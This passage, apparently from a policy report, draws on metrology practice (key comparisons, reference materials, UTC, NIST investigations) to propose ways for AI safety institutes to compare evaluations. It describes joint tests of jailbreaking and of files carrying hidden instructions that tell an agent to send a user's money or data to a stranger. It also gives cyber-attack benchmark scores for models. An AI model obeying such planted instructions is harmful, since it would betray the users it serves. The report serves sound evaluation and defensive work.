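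Outsiders could find these errors because the questions were public. Keller and colleagues list the effect of publishing benchmarks on later testing as an open question. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is to explain an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive data, partly to avoid contamination. There is little alternative to withholding questions about weapons. But errors in a secret answer key can go uncorrected for years, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly private set of mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which made the set, admitted that it should have been more open about this.

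### A frozen model as a reference

A benchmark helps to check models, but an institute needs something else to check its own test set-up, and it could use an open-weight model for this. The institute would save an exact copy of the model, have several laboratories run it on the same tasks, and publish the agreed scores with their uncertainties. Any evaluator could then run the same model and compare results. If the agreed score were 42 ± 3% and the evaluator got 31%, they would look for a broken tool or a wrong setting before testing anything new.

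Such faults are common. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on several companies' hosting services, all running the same weights. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 93% on the best-scoring service and 80% on Microsoft's Azure, where the software had been ignoring a setting for how long the model should reason.

Anyone can copy a frozen model perfectly, unlike a metal cylinder, and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) reveals any change to it. The model also can't have memorised questions written after its training ended, so it gives a baseline for detecting leaks. Its weights stay fixed, but graders, websites and the software that runs the model all change. If these changes shift the scores, an institute with a single reference model might blame the model's randomness. With two or three different reference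 models, it could see all their scores move together and look for the cause in its set-up.

Commutability is a harder problem, because a reference model may not respond to a faulty set-up the way a newer model does. An old model may give up on a hacking task after ten minutes, so a faulty two-hour time limit would never affect its score. The same limit would cut off a newer model that works for six hours. The set-up would pass a check with the old model and still give the wrong score for the new one. Institutes would therefore need reference models of different strengths, and would have to add a stronger one every year or so. Even then, a reference model could never show that an institute had found the best prompts for a new system.

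No AI safety institute is known to have issued a reference model with agreed scores and uncertainties, but other organisations have built parts of one. MLPerf, a family of speed tests for AI hardware, supplies fixed models with published accuracies, and a system's speed generally counts only if it reaches at least 99% of the reference accuracy. In September 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a tool that compares other companies' hosting of its open-weight model Kimi K2 with its own hosting. Both check whether someone is running a model properly, and an institute could extend the idea to agents and dangerous tasks at modest cost.

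### Issuing and retiring a benchmark

An institute could adapt NIST's procedure as follows.

1. *State the purpose.* Write down which decision the benchmark should inform, and the range of ability over which it can tell models apart.
2. *Release a test version.* Give it to outside evaluators free of charge, in return for their results and any answers they dispute. Label it as unsuitable for public claims.
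3. *Grade the answers.* Have two specialists answer each question without seeing the key. Certify an answer only if both match the key or a third person resolves the disagreement. Mark answers with weaker support as provisional, score them separately, and remove questions that have no clear answer.
4. *Divide the questions at random.* Publish one part, keep another secret for official results, and seal a third for rare checks, as the BIPM did with its official copies.
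5. *Issue a certificate.* Give the version number, test conditions, estimated error rate and expiry date. List who wrote and paid for the questions and who has seen them. Explain how the institute chose them, since unexplained constants in cryptographic standards have caused years of suspicion.
6. *Track exposure.* Record every time the secret questions pass through a company's servers. Compare scores on the public, secret and sealed parts.
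7. *Suspend, correct or downgrade.* Stop official use when there is a credible doubt about the answers. Publish corrections under a new version number and tell registered users.
8. *Retire the benchmark.* Do this when the best models come close to the ceiling that wrong answers set, or when public scores clearly exceed sealed ones. Then publish the secret questions, unless they are dangerous, so that outsiders can check past results.

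The sealed part will catch only large leaks. With 500 public and 200 sealed questions, a model that scores about 70% could show a gap of nearly eight percentage points between the two parts by chance alone. Using the sealed part more often wouldn't help much and would increase the risk of exposing its questions.

One objection is that few institutes can pay for all this. If two specialists each spent two hours per question on 500 questions, checking the answer key would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and the benchmark might last 18 months. Biologists and security experts who can do this work are expensive, and the American centre could not maintain many benchmarks this way on its budget.

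NIST can't meet all the demand for reference materials either. It makes its certified materials mostly for expert customers and commercial producers, who use them to check the cheaper samples that laboratories consume every day. Beauchamp and colleagues also call it wasteful to make a material better than its users need. AI safety institutes could share a few carefully checked benchmarks among the members of the Network, reserve full certification for questions that a government decision depends on, and leave everyday benchmarks to universities and companies. Even so, they would probably have to give up some new benchmarks to maintain old ones, which is a hard choice when their funders and staff get more credit for new work.

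## Comparing results between institutes

An institute that checks its methods only against its own reference materials can be wrong for years without noticing, because any error in a material affects every check. Metrologists look for such errors with key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing. Most of the rules for these comparisons exist because even honest scientists tend to get the answer they expect.

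### How a key comparison works

BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the general rules, and recent comparison reports still cite this version. Committees for particular fields add their own rules. The committee for measurements of light has one of the more detailed sets (CCPR, 2019).

A committee of specialists decides which comparisons its field needs, and a *pilot institute* runs each one. The pilot normally pays for the sample and for organising the comparison, while participants pay for their own measurements.

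The pilot institute writes a protocol before anyone takes measurements. The protocol identifies the sample by serial number, sets the timetable, lists the main sources of uncertainty, and states how the pilot will calculate the reference value. The pilot often takes part in the comparison itself, so fixing the formula in advance stops it from trying several and keeping the one that makes its own result look best. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, explains a task group's proposal to relax this rule so that participants agree in advance only on how to select the method. The reason is that statisticians usually want to see data before choosing a model for them. The change would keep most of the protection, provided the selection procedure leaves little room for discretion.

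The protocol specifies how to handle the sample but need not specify how to measure it, because the purpose is to compare what each institute can do with its own methods. If all the institutes used the same method, they could all make the same mistake and still get matching results.

The sample may then go from one institute to the next, or the pilot may exchange samples with each participant separately. BIPM prefers staff to carry delicate samples by hand, and wants a warning note on other packages so that nobody in a shipping department opens them.

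Each institute reports its result within six weeks of finishing, with an uncertainty budget, a table of every source of uncertainty and its size. The pilot leaves out any value that arrives without one, because nobody could tell whether it differed significantly from the others. Under CCPR's rules, participants also review one another's budgets before they see any results. They send questions through the pilot, which removes the sender's name. At this stage, an institute may revise its budget only to increase its total uncertainty.

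If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check for numerical errors but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the anomaly. A scientist who knew that a result was 3% too high would look for reasons to subtract 3%, and would probably stop after finding one. If the institute finds no numerical error, its result stands.

CCPR's method helps an institute find faults in its measurements without revealing the pilot's values. Suppose an institute has measured three light detectors. The pilot divides each of the institute's values by its own value for the same detector, then divides the three ratios by their average. The institute can then see that one detector is out of line with the other two, perhaps because it was damaged in transit, but not whether its own readings are high or low overall.

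Next, the pilot sends participants a confidential report called *Draft A*, which gives every result under the institute's name and proposes a reference value. From then on, CCPR doesn't let institutes correct their own errors, although the general rules still allow them to fix typing mistakes. An institute can't normally withdraw unless the cause lay outside its laboratory, such as a drifting sample. If institutes could withdraw freely, those with poor results would leave, and the published comparison would show only agreement. NIST's face recognition tests have a similar rule.

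Once all participants approve the report, it becomes *Draft B* and goes to the committee. Participants may then discuss their measured values in public, but the reference value stays confidential until the committee approves it. The final report then enters the BIPM's public database. According to BIPM's *CIPM MRA Comparison reports*, the bureau has published the reports on its own site since the end of 2025, and they previously appeared in a supplement to the journal *Metrologia*.

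An institute that considers its result unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with one other institute, but the old result stays on the record. An institute whose result contradicts its declared capabilities must fix the problem or risk losing recognition for those capabilities.

### Practising without risk

These rules would deter beginners if every comparison counted as a test of competence. Metrologists therefore also run *pilot studies*, which are comparisons for developing a method in a new field or for training staff. The BIPM doesn't register them in its database, and an institute normally can't prove its competence with a pilot study alone.

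An inexperienced institute can also join a real comparison in "pilot study" mode. It measures the same sample as the other participants and learns how well it did, but its result doesn't affect the reference value and its name doesn't appear in the database. It has to choose this mode before the measurements start, because otherwise it could avoid having a bad result counted by calling it a pilot.

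### Calculating who agrees

The usual reference value is a weighted mean, in which more precise results count for more. If institute *i* reports a value xᵢ with standard uncertainty uᵢ, then

x_ref = Σ(xᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²)  and  u_ref = 1 / √Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

An institute's *degree of equivalence* consists of two numbers, its deviation from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

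dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref  and  U(dᵢ) = 2√(uᵢ² − u_ref²)

The sign under the root is minus because the institute's own result contributed to the reference value, so the two are correlated. If the pilot left the institute's result out of the mean, the sign is plus. Dividing the deviation by its expanded uncertainty gives the *normalised error*, E_n = dᵢ / U(dᵢ). A value between −1 and 1 means the institute agrees with the reference within its stated uncertainty.

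Suppose three AI safety institutes measure the share of hacking tasks a model can solve, and the reference value is 0.666 with a standard uncertainty of 0.022.

| Institute | Score | Standard uncertainty | Deviation | Expanded uncertainty of deviation | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.066 | 0.090 | −0.74 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.04 | +0.054 | 0.067 | +0.80 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.03 | −0.006 | 0.042 | −0.15 |

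All three agree, even though A and B are 12 percentage points apart, because that difference is within their stated uncertainties. A newspaper might wrongly report that the British and Japanese governments disagreed about a dangerous model.

Suppose B had instead claimed an uncertainty of 0.02. Its result would carry 62% of the weight and raise the reference value to 0.691. B would be closer to the reference value than before, with a deviation of 0.029, but it would fail because its E_n would be 1.16. Its overconfidence would also bring A closer to failing, moving A's E_n from −0.74 to −0.96.

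CCPR limits this kind of damage with a cut-off, set at the average of the uncertainties at or below the median. When weighting the results, the pilot raises any smaller uncertainty to the cut-off. Here the cut-off would be 0.025 and the reference value would fall back to 0.683, but B would still fail. If the results as a group are too scattered for their stated uncertainties, the pilot can propose adding the same extra variance to every institute's uncertainty, which in effect admits that at least one of them has missed a source of error.

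The calculation changes if the institutes all use the same tasks. Suppose the choice of tasks contributes 0.02 to each institute's uncertainty. An unusually easy set would raise all three scores together, so it can't explain why B scored higher than A. The pilot should therefore remove this component before testing for agreement, which makes the test stricter and raises B's original E_n from 0.80 to 0.89. If the reference value is meant to cover similar tasks that nobody has written yet, the pilot should then add the 0.02 back once, to the reference value's uncertainty. That uncertainty would then be 0.026, whereas treating the three results as fully independent would understate it as 0.022.

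Agreement on shared tasks also does not rule out faults common to all the institutes. If the answer key is wrong, three careful institutes will get the same wrong score.

A weighted mean is also the wrong reference for some AI measurements. When an institute measures the most a model can do, elicitation errors mainly push scores down. Suppose two institutes find that a model solves 20% of the tasks, and a third, with better tools, finds that it solves 60%. If the third institute's transcripts show no cheating, 60% is the best evidence of what the model can do, and the other two have missed something that averaging the scores would hide. For these measurements, the institutes should use the highest verified score as the reference and treat each institute's shortfall from it as a measure of how well that institute elicits.

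### A kilogram by consensus

Metrologists have recently faced a serious disagreement about the kilogram, one of their most basic units. Since the kilogram was redefined in 2019, any institute with the right equipment can produce its own from the Planck constant. It can use a Kibble balance, which balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force. Or it can calculate the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the sphere's volume and the spacing of its crystal lattice.

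In 2017, two years before the kilogram was redefined, some of the eight available results for the Planck constant differed by as much as four standard uncertainties (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). The committee for mass therefore asked institutes not to pass on their own kilograms to customers until their experiments agreed better. In the meantime, they would all use an agreed *consensus value* and update it after each comparison.

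The table gives the results in micrograms (millionths of a gram) relative to the mass unit that the BIPM maintains with its metal cylinders.

| Comparison | Experiments | Reference value and standard uncertainty | Consensus value adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | −18.8 ± 7.5 | −2, from February 2021 |
| 2021 | 9 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | −7, from March 2023 |
| 2024 | 10 | −10.7 ± 6.4 | −12, from March 2026 |

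The values in the two columns move in opposite directions because each consensus value is based on several sets of data, and the first two included older results that brought them closer to zero. The average of the three reference values is −14.9 micrograms. Adopting it would have shifted the world's kilogram by about 8 micrograms, but the committee aims to limit each change to 5, so it chose −12.

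Each consensus value has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms, although the statistical uncertainty of the latest average is only 4.7. The committee chose the larger figure because it is typical of a mature experiment. NIST's *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour* tells American laboratories to update by subtracting 5 micrograms if their standards follow the 2023 value, or 10 if they follow the 2021 value.

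*Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) describes the latest comparison. Each institute measured one or two of its own one-kilogram standards and sent them to the BIPM, which compared them with one another. The BIPM's mass scale only had to stay stable during the comparison. Any error in the scale would have affected every standard equally and cancelled out of the differences between them, just as the difficulty of shared tasks does.

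A Chinese institute's two standards gave results 195 micrograms apart. The organisers asked the institute to check its figures, and it found nothing wrong. The organisers guessed that one of the standards, B22, had lost mass before its first stability check, and agreed with the institute to leave it out. This was a generous reading of the rule on withdrawals, since nobody had established a cause. But the report includes B22's result and the reasons for leaving it out, so readers can judge the decision for themselves.

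The largest disagreement was between Canada's institute and Germany's PTB, whose kilograms differed by 50 micrograms in 2021, with a combined standard uncertainty of 18 micrograms. By 2024 the difference had fallen to 28 micrograms. PTB had found a fault in how it analysed X-ray measurements of the thin surface layer on its silicon spheres, and correcting it raised the layer's calculated mass by about 14 micrograms. This accounts for roughly half of the change in PTB's result since 2021. PTB concluded that the fault had also affected its 2019 and 2021 results, but the published tables still show the original values. Readers can therefore see both what PTB believed at the time and how far off it probably was.

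In 2024, Canada's result differed from the reference value by 20.2 micrograms, with an expanded uncertainty of 19.8 micrograms, so its E_n was 1.02. Stock and colleagues still conclude that the results are consistent as a group. That is reasonable, because if ten independent institutes all state correct 95% ranges, at least one range will miss the true value about 40% of the time.

AI safety institutes could borrow the idea of a consensus value for scores on defined tasks. When their results disagreed, they would publish one agreed score with a generous uncertainty, alongside each institute's own result, until they understood the disagreement. Most users of the kilogram care more that everyone has the same one than that it is exactly right, and 12 micrograms is too little for a shopkeeper to notice. Being right matters much more to a government deciding whether a model is dangerous, so it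 should also see the individual results.

### The Network's joint exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each member institute's role in them, found none after July 2025.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise as a trial in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text.

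The second, in February 2025, examined whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages. Singapore led the work. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also credits Japan and the UK with leading roles. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

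The institutes gave two open-weight models 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They tested in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, and translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Native speakers then did the same, and their judgment overrode the model's where the two disagreed.

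Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percentage points. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest on intellectual property. But the exercise was mainly about methods, and it revealed many reasons why two institutes might score the same model differently.

- *Translation.* A literal translation may keep English names or refer to Japanese media figures whom readers elsewhere don't know. The model then faces a different test in each language.
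- *Mixed answers.* In several languages, models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. Judges could reasonably differ over such a response.
- *Manners.* In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which makes refusals harder to count.
- *Human inconsistency.* Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

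It is also unclear which models were tested. Vij and colleagues name them as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) and say that both have 20 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But the open-weight versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion. Either the name or the size must be wrong, so another institute that wanted to repeat the test would not know which model to download. Metrologists prevent this confusion by recording a sample's serial number in the protocol, and a checksum would do the same for a model.

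The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. AISI led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both strands.

The strand on fraud and leaks had 79 tasks of each kind, in nine languages. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a third group, the request left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message. An agent was right to refuse to help with a fake passport, but it failed if it refused an innocent request.

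Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Some of the benchmarks used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so a tool's reply could change between runs. The institutes wrote fixed replies by hand instead. This made the test less flexible but let them test every language under the same conditions, much as a metrologist would choose a stable sample over a more lifelike one.

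Singapore's team had also learned from the previous exercise and this time used two judge models, one large and one small, although the small one's developer claimed support only for English. To calculate the pass rate, the institutes divided the number of passes by the number of all tasks, apparently including those that nobody could assess because of a technical failure. A model that often crashed in Telugu would therefore look less safe in Telugu.

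### Pilot studies by another name

The table compares the rules for key comparisons with the Network's language-based tests (the February exercise and the July strand on fraud and leaks).

| Key comparison rule | What the Network did |
|---|---|
| One institute takes charge | Singapore did so both times. |
| The protocol is final before anyone measures | Institutes shared test data and written guides, but added a new category for odd cases during the February exercise. |
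| Each institute measures independently | Singapore ran nearly all the tests. Japan and Australia each repeated one language in February, and France and South Korea ran variations in July. |
| Every result has an uncertainty | The February results come from one run per language. Earlier repeat runs in a few languages had seemed consistent. |
| Nobody sees other results before reporting | In July the human annotators could consult the judge models' verdicts. |
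| The report gives a reference value and degrees of equivalence | There were too few independent results to calculate them. |
| The report links each result to a name | The February report lists the participants but doesn't say which model got which score. |

The rule about seeing other results may matter most. The institutes wanted to know how often judge models disagree with people, but a tired annotator who can see the model's verdict will sometimes go along with it. The measured disagreement would then be too low. Having some annotators work without seeing the verdicts would show how large this effect is.

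The Network's exercises were pilot studies by metrology's standards. That was reasonable, since the Network said their main purpose was to work on methods, and a field that can't yet agree on what counts as a refusal isn't ready to rank its institutes. But a pilot study doesn't show that a member's results are reliable, so a government shouldn't cite these exercises as a reason to accept another country's evaluation. To show that, the Network would need a comparison in which several institutes test the same model in the same language and report separately.

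Since the exercises, members have concentrated on written guidance. AISI says that the Network's July 2026 best-practice document should make evaluations easier to compare, and that it complements NIST AI 800-2. The document covers objectives, elicitation, the settings used to run a model, the criteria for scoring answers, the logs to keep and common ways to find bugs. Members plan to work next on shared practices for testing agents.

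This guidance will remove some accidental differences between institutes, such as different limits on answer length. But institutes that follow the same written advice can still get different results, and only comparing those results would reveal the difference. The guidance could also hide a problem if it led them all to use the same poor method.

A common format for reporting results would also help institutes compare them. CCM's *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022) gives metrologists who measure mass such a format. In February 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed that templates are an effective way to make evaluations transparent and repeatable, but discussions with industry produced no consensus on how flexible the templates should be.

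A first real comparison could have two parts. In the first, all the institutes would run a frozen reference model with identical prompts, tools and computing budget, to expose faulty set-ups. In the second, each institute would choose the prompts and tools it thought best, within the same budget. The second part would show which institutes are good at elicitation, and it is closer to what metrologists do. Less experienced members could take part in pilot study mode.

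### Eighteen months in transit

One objection to these comparisons is that they take too long. Under the BIPM rules, a sample may circulate for up to 18 months, and results should normally be ready for the committee's next meeting in about three years. CCM calls its comparisons "usually multi-year efforts". An AI model that was new when the protocol went out would be several generations old by the time the report appeared.

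However, much of that time goes on moving and protecting an object. A model and its test tasks are files, so ten institutes can download them on the same afternoon and start work together, without customs papers, insurance or a plan for handling damage. Metrologists also have to check that the sample hasn't changed in transit, whereas a checksum can verify a file in minutes. In the latest kilogram comparison, the institutes weighed all 18 standards before and after the trip, and the BIPM had to correct for changes of up to 15 micrograms.

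The paperwork is slow too. CCPR allows six months from the last measurement to Draft A, and another four to Draft B. Software could do part of this work. Each institute could submit its scores and uncertainties in a standard format, and a program could check for missing entries and calculate the reference value with a formula agreed in advance. If the institutes sealed their results until a common deadline, nobody would need to trust the pilot to keep them secret.

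People would still have to agree on the protocol, question one another's uncertainty budgets, check transcripts for cheating and approve the drafts. Rushing these steps would remove much of the benefit. As a rough estimate, institutes with a standing protocol could allow about three months: three weeks for testing, three for checking results and uncertainty budgets, and six for the two drafts.

Even the kilogram comparison was faster than the general limits suggest. Most participants made their main measurements between September 2024 and February 2025, and the BIPM weighed the standards in March and early April. The report was ready in December, and the new consensus value took effect on 1 March 2026. Sending all the standards straight to the BIPM, rather than from one institute to the next, helped speed up the comparison.

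Measurement institutes compare kilograms to find out whether they can trust one another's weighing, not to learn the mass of a particular cylinder. They then apply the result to thousands of objects that were never in the comparison. The protocol states in advance which measurement services the result will support, a scope metrologists call "how far the light shines". AI safety institutes could likewise compare their methods on an old open-weight model and use the result as evidence about their tests of new models.

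Comparison results go out of date faster in AI. A Kibble balance works much the same from one year to the next, but an institute that got the best performance out of last year's model may not know how to do the same with a new one that works for hours and manages other agents. The institutes would therefore probably need to run a comparison at least once a year, using a recent model each time. Rerunning the previous year's model as well would show whether an institute's results had shifted, just as the BIPM's metal cylinders reveal shifts in kilogram measurements.

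Closed models are harder to compare across institutes because they stay on the developer's servers, and the developer might update the model halfway through or give one government a different version. The developer would have to promise to keep one version unchanged until the last institute had finished. Some test tasks are also too sensitive to share, even between allies. Comparing results on similar but harmless tasks would give weaker evidence, but it could still expose broken tools and careless grading.

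### When comparisons multiply

Metrologists have also learned that comparisons can take up too much effort. By 2016, after more than 15 years of the CIPM MRA, its database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 recognised capabilities, and some institute directors had asked for a review. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) accepted that the total effort should not rise further and should fall where possible.

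The group wanted each comparison to support as many capabilities as the science allowed, and asked committees to plan comparisons years ahead. It was not trying to reduce the number of comparisons. When one sample has to go from institute to institute, it recommended that usually no more than three institutes from each region take part. Those institutes then repeat the exercise with their neighbours, which ties the regional results to the same reference value. The group also wanted reviews to be more thorough where a wrong entry could do more harm.

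Institutes had treated the number of their recognised capabilities as a sign of success, which gave some a reason to split one service into many entries. The group told them to measure instead what share of their services the entries covered.

At the end of 2025, BIPM counted 2,010 comparisons and 26,157 capabilities. The number of capabilities had risen by about 9% since the 2016 review, so the advice on restraint may have worked. The number of comparisons had risen by more than 40%, but the database keeps old ones, so the total is a poor measure of the current workload.

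The Network should decide early which comparisons it needs, although it is a long way from having too many. If ten members together ran five comparisons a year, and each comparison took every member four weeks of one person's time, they would need 200 working weeks, or more than four full-time jobs. AISI could spare its share, but a smaller institute might have to take the time from its only cybersecurity specialist. The Network could sensibly begin with one comparison a year on cyber capability, where tasks are easiest to share and success is easiest to check.

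## Publishing preliminary findings

Even a quick comparison between institutes takes about three months, and people start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. An institute that publishes its first week's results can reach ministers, banks and software companies while they are still deciding what to do. But those results may be wrong, and a correction seldom reaches everyone who saw the original. If the institute waits until it is sure, people may have stopped using the model by the time the results come out.

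Metrology institutes have the same problem and often solve it by publishing a preliminary version first and a firmer one later. They label each output with its status, as with the grades of reference values and Draft A and Draft B of a comparison, and tell users how the firmer version will follow.

### World time, weekly and monthly

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the basis of civil time everywhere, but its exact value isn't known until weeks afterwards. The BIPM calculates it as a weighted average of about 420 atomic clocks in 85 laboratories. Each laboratory keeps its own running version of UTC and needs to know how far that version differs from the calculated one. The BIPM's monthly bulletin, *Circular T*, gives this difference for every fifth day and has appeared without interruption since March 1988.

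Collini, in *How UTC is computed*, describes how the BIPM's Time Department prepares each issue.

1. *Collecting.* Laboratories send in the previous month's clock readings by the 4th. Staff remind the 10 to 15 laboratories that are late, and more than half of those usually deliver.
2. *Checking the inputs.* Over the next few days, staff look for clocks that appear to have jumped. If every clock in a laboratory jumped together, the laboratory's own version of UTC probably moved. Staff ask the laboratory what happened. Some laboratories report a deliberate adjustment with the wrong sign, so staff also try the opposite sign to see whether the clock then makes sense.
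3. *Calculating.* On the 8th or 9th, staff run the algorithm, work out the uncertainties and prepare a draft.
4. *Final check.* The whole department verifies the draft, and the BIPM publishes it from the 10th onwards.

A laboratory whose clock went wrong on 1 July may therefore not find out until about 10 August. To shorten the wait, the BIPM also publishes a rapid version of UTC, called UTCr, every Wednesday, with a value for each day of the previous week. Panfilo's *UTC and UTCr algorithms* reports that UTCr uses about 300 clocks in 62 laboratories and judges each clock's stability on four weeks of data instead of twelve months. The process is almost fully automated, so people check UTCr much less. The BIPM aims to keep it within a billionth of a second of UTC.

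The BIPM was slow to give the rapid version official status. It began weekly trials in January 2012. That year the committee responsible for time recommended continuing the trial and reviewing it in 2013 before making it routine (CCTF, *Regular calculation and publication of rapid UTC (UTCr)*, 2012). BIPM's *UTCr_1325* (2013), a weekly issue from June of that year, still has the words "pilot experiment" above the figures. The rapid version became an official product a month later. The committee had also noted that *Circular T* is the only way to make a laboratory's time traceable to UTC. A laboratory can use the weekly figures to adjust its clocks, but not to prove to a customer that the clocks are right.

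The BIPM checks the accuracy of its weekly figures against the definitive values it later calculates for the same days. Its *Report on Rapid UTC (UTCr)* (2017) shows that the standard deviation of the difference rose from 1.1 nanoseconds in 2014 to 1.4 in 2015 and 2016. Staff tested possible causes on 64 weeks of data. Two changes to the calculation would have cut the standard deviation from 1.57 to 0.78 nanoseconds, and the largest sudden step from 5.3 to 2.4. Staff also found that some laboratories had sent different data for the weekly and monthly calculations, mostly because of mistakes in the weekly reports. The BIPM changed the algorithm again in July 2025, after running the new version alongside the old one.

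An AI safety institute could keep a similar record by listing each preliminary score next to the final one. After twenty or so models, it would know how much its first-week scores tend to change and could report that as an uncertainty.

Even a definitive value can be imperfect. The BIPM never corrects its monthly time scale after publication, even when better data arrive. It puts the improvements into a separate scale, which Panfilo calls the BIPM's best frequency reference, and each new version of that scale replaces the last. Most users need a value that doesn't change, while a physicist comparing clocks over ten years needs the best account of the past. An AI institute could similarly distinguish the score on which a government based a decision from the institute's current best estimate.

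### From draft to guidance

NIST's guidance documents take a longer route, and the public can comment along the way.

1. *Call for ideas.* NIST sometimes asks for opinions before it writes anything. In NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), issued on 4 November, it gave people until 18 December to comment on planned changes to a cryptography guide.
2. *Initial public draft.* Staff write the document, colleagues review it internally, and NIST publishes it with a deadline for comments.
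3. *Further drafts.* NIST may issue another draft if it changes a lot. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) on the misuse of AI models reached a second public draft in January 2025. A "final public draft", such as NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), gives people a last chance to object.
4. *Final version.* Until this appears, according to a notice that NIST prints in its publications, any existing guidelines "remain operative".

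NIST also includes a draft's status in its report number. In a list of references, it gives one report's number as "NIST IR 8546 ipd", where "ipd" stands for initial public draft, so anyone who copies the reference keeps the warning that the report is a draft.

NIST can also skip the draft stage. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents might exceed their instructions. The document came out as "Ver 1.0", and the agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. Its "TLP:CLEAR" label means that anyone may share it, but doesn't show how sure the agencies are of the content, so an AI finding needs separate labels for who may read it and how certain it is. By comparison, NIST held a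 workshop on AI incidents on 14 May and announced the report on it on 2 November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

### Five years of findings from Surfside

NIST also investigates building failures, where people want answers at once but the evidence takes years to examine. On 24 June 2021, part of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people. Investigators started work within days and reported their findings in stages.

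- *April 2025.* Three of them shared technical details with structural engineers. NIST hoped this would help the findings lead to better building codes.
- *June 2025.* NIST (2025) released a video of preliminary findings. It was 90 minutes long, according to ANSI's *NIST Champlain Towers Investigation Brings Building Safety Standards into Focus* (2025), and the team had reviewed two dozen hypotheses.
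- *Later in 2025.* The Biscayne Times reported that the collapse had probably started in the pool deck and not in the tower, but that NIST had not yet made a final determination.
- *22 June 2026.* NIST (2026) released its technical findings on the cause.

The last stage gave a much more specific answer. ABC News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that two connections between garage columns and the pool deck began to fail about three weeks before the collapse. The rest of the deck was too weak to take the extra load. In some places the design had provided less than half the strength the building code required, later work had added sand and paving, and some of the reinforcing steel had corroded.

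Each announcement was more specific than the one before, and the 2026 findings supported the early focus on the pool deck. Investigators can safely name the part of the building involved before they identify the exact connection. An AI institute could likewise announce that a model can attack a small company network well before the institute can estimate how often the attack would succeed.

In 2022, without waiting for the investigators' findings, Florida's legislators required apartment owners' associations to keep enough money in reserve for major repairs. Some owners then faced large fees, and legislators later loosened the rules. Reserves help with neglected maintenance, but the investigators found that the building had been too weak from the start. An earlier preliminary finding might have prompted the state to look harder at old designs as well.

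Sources describe the status of the investigation differently. The Associated Press called the June 2026 release a "final report", while NIST uses the title "Technical Findings" on its project page. The law behind these investigations also requires recommendations for better codes and practices, so work may continue after the cause has been explained. Journalists on a deadline may miss the difference between findings and a final report.

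NIST's own investigators and an advisory committee of outside experts review this work, and NIST has sometimes asked the public to review it too. In August 2008 it published a draft report on 7 World Trade Center, a New York skyscraper that fell on 11 September 2001, and allowed about three and a half weeks for comments. In the draft, NIST stated that the building had fallen more slowly than it would have in free fall. David Chandler, a physics teacher who had measured the fall on video, objected. In the final report that November, NIST accepted that the building had been in free fall for about 2.25 seconds, though it still concluded that fire had caused the collapse.

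### Kimi K3 in seven days

Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights publicly by 27 July. AISI and the American centre, then called CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Companies and governments therefore had the results four days before the weights were due out, after which nobody could recall them.

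The institutes ran two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for reaching milestones, the hardest of which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a mock company network with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

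| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

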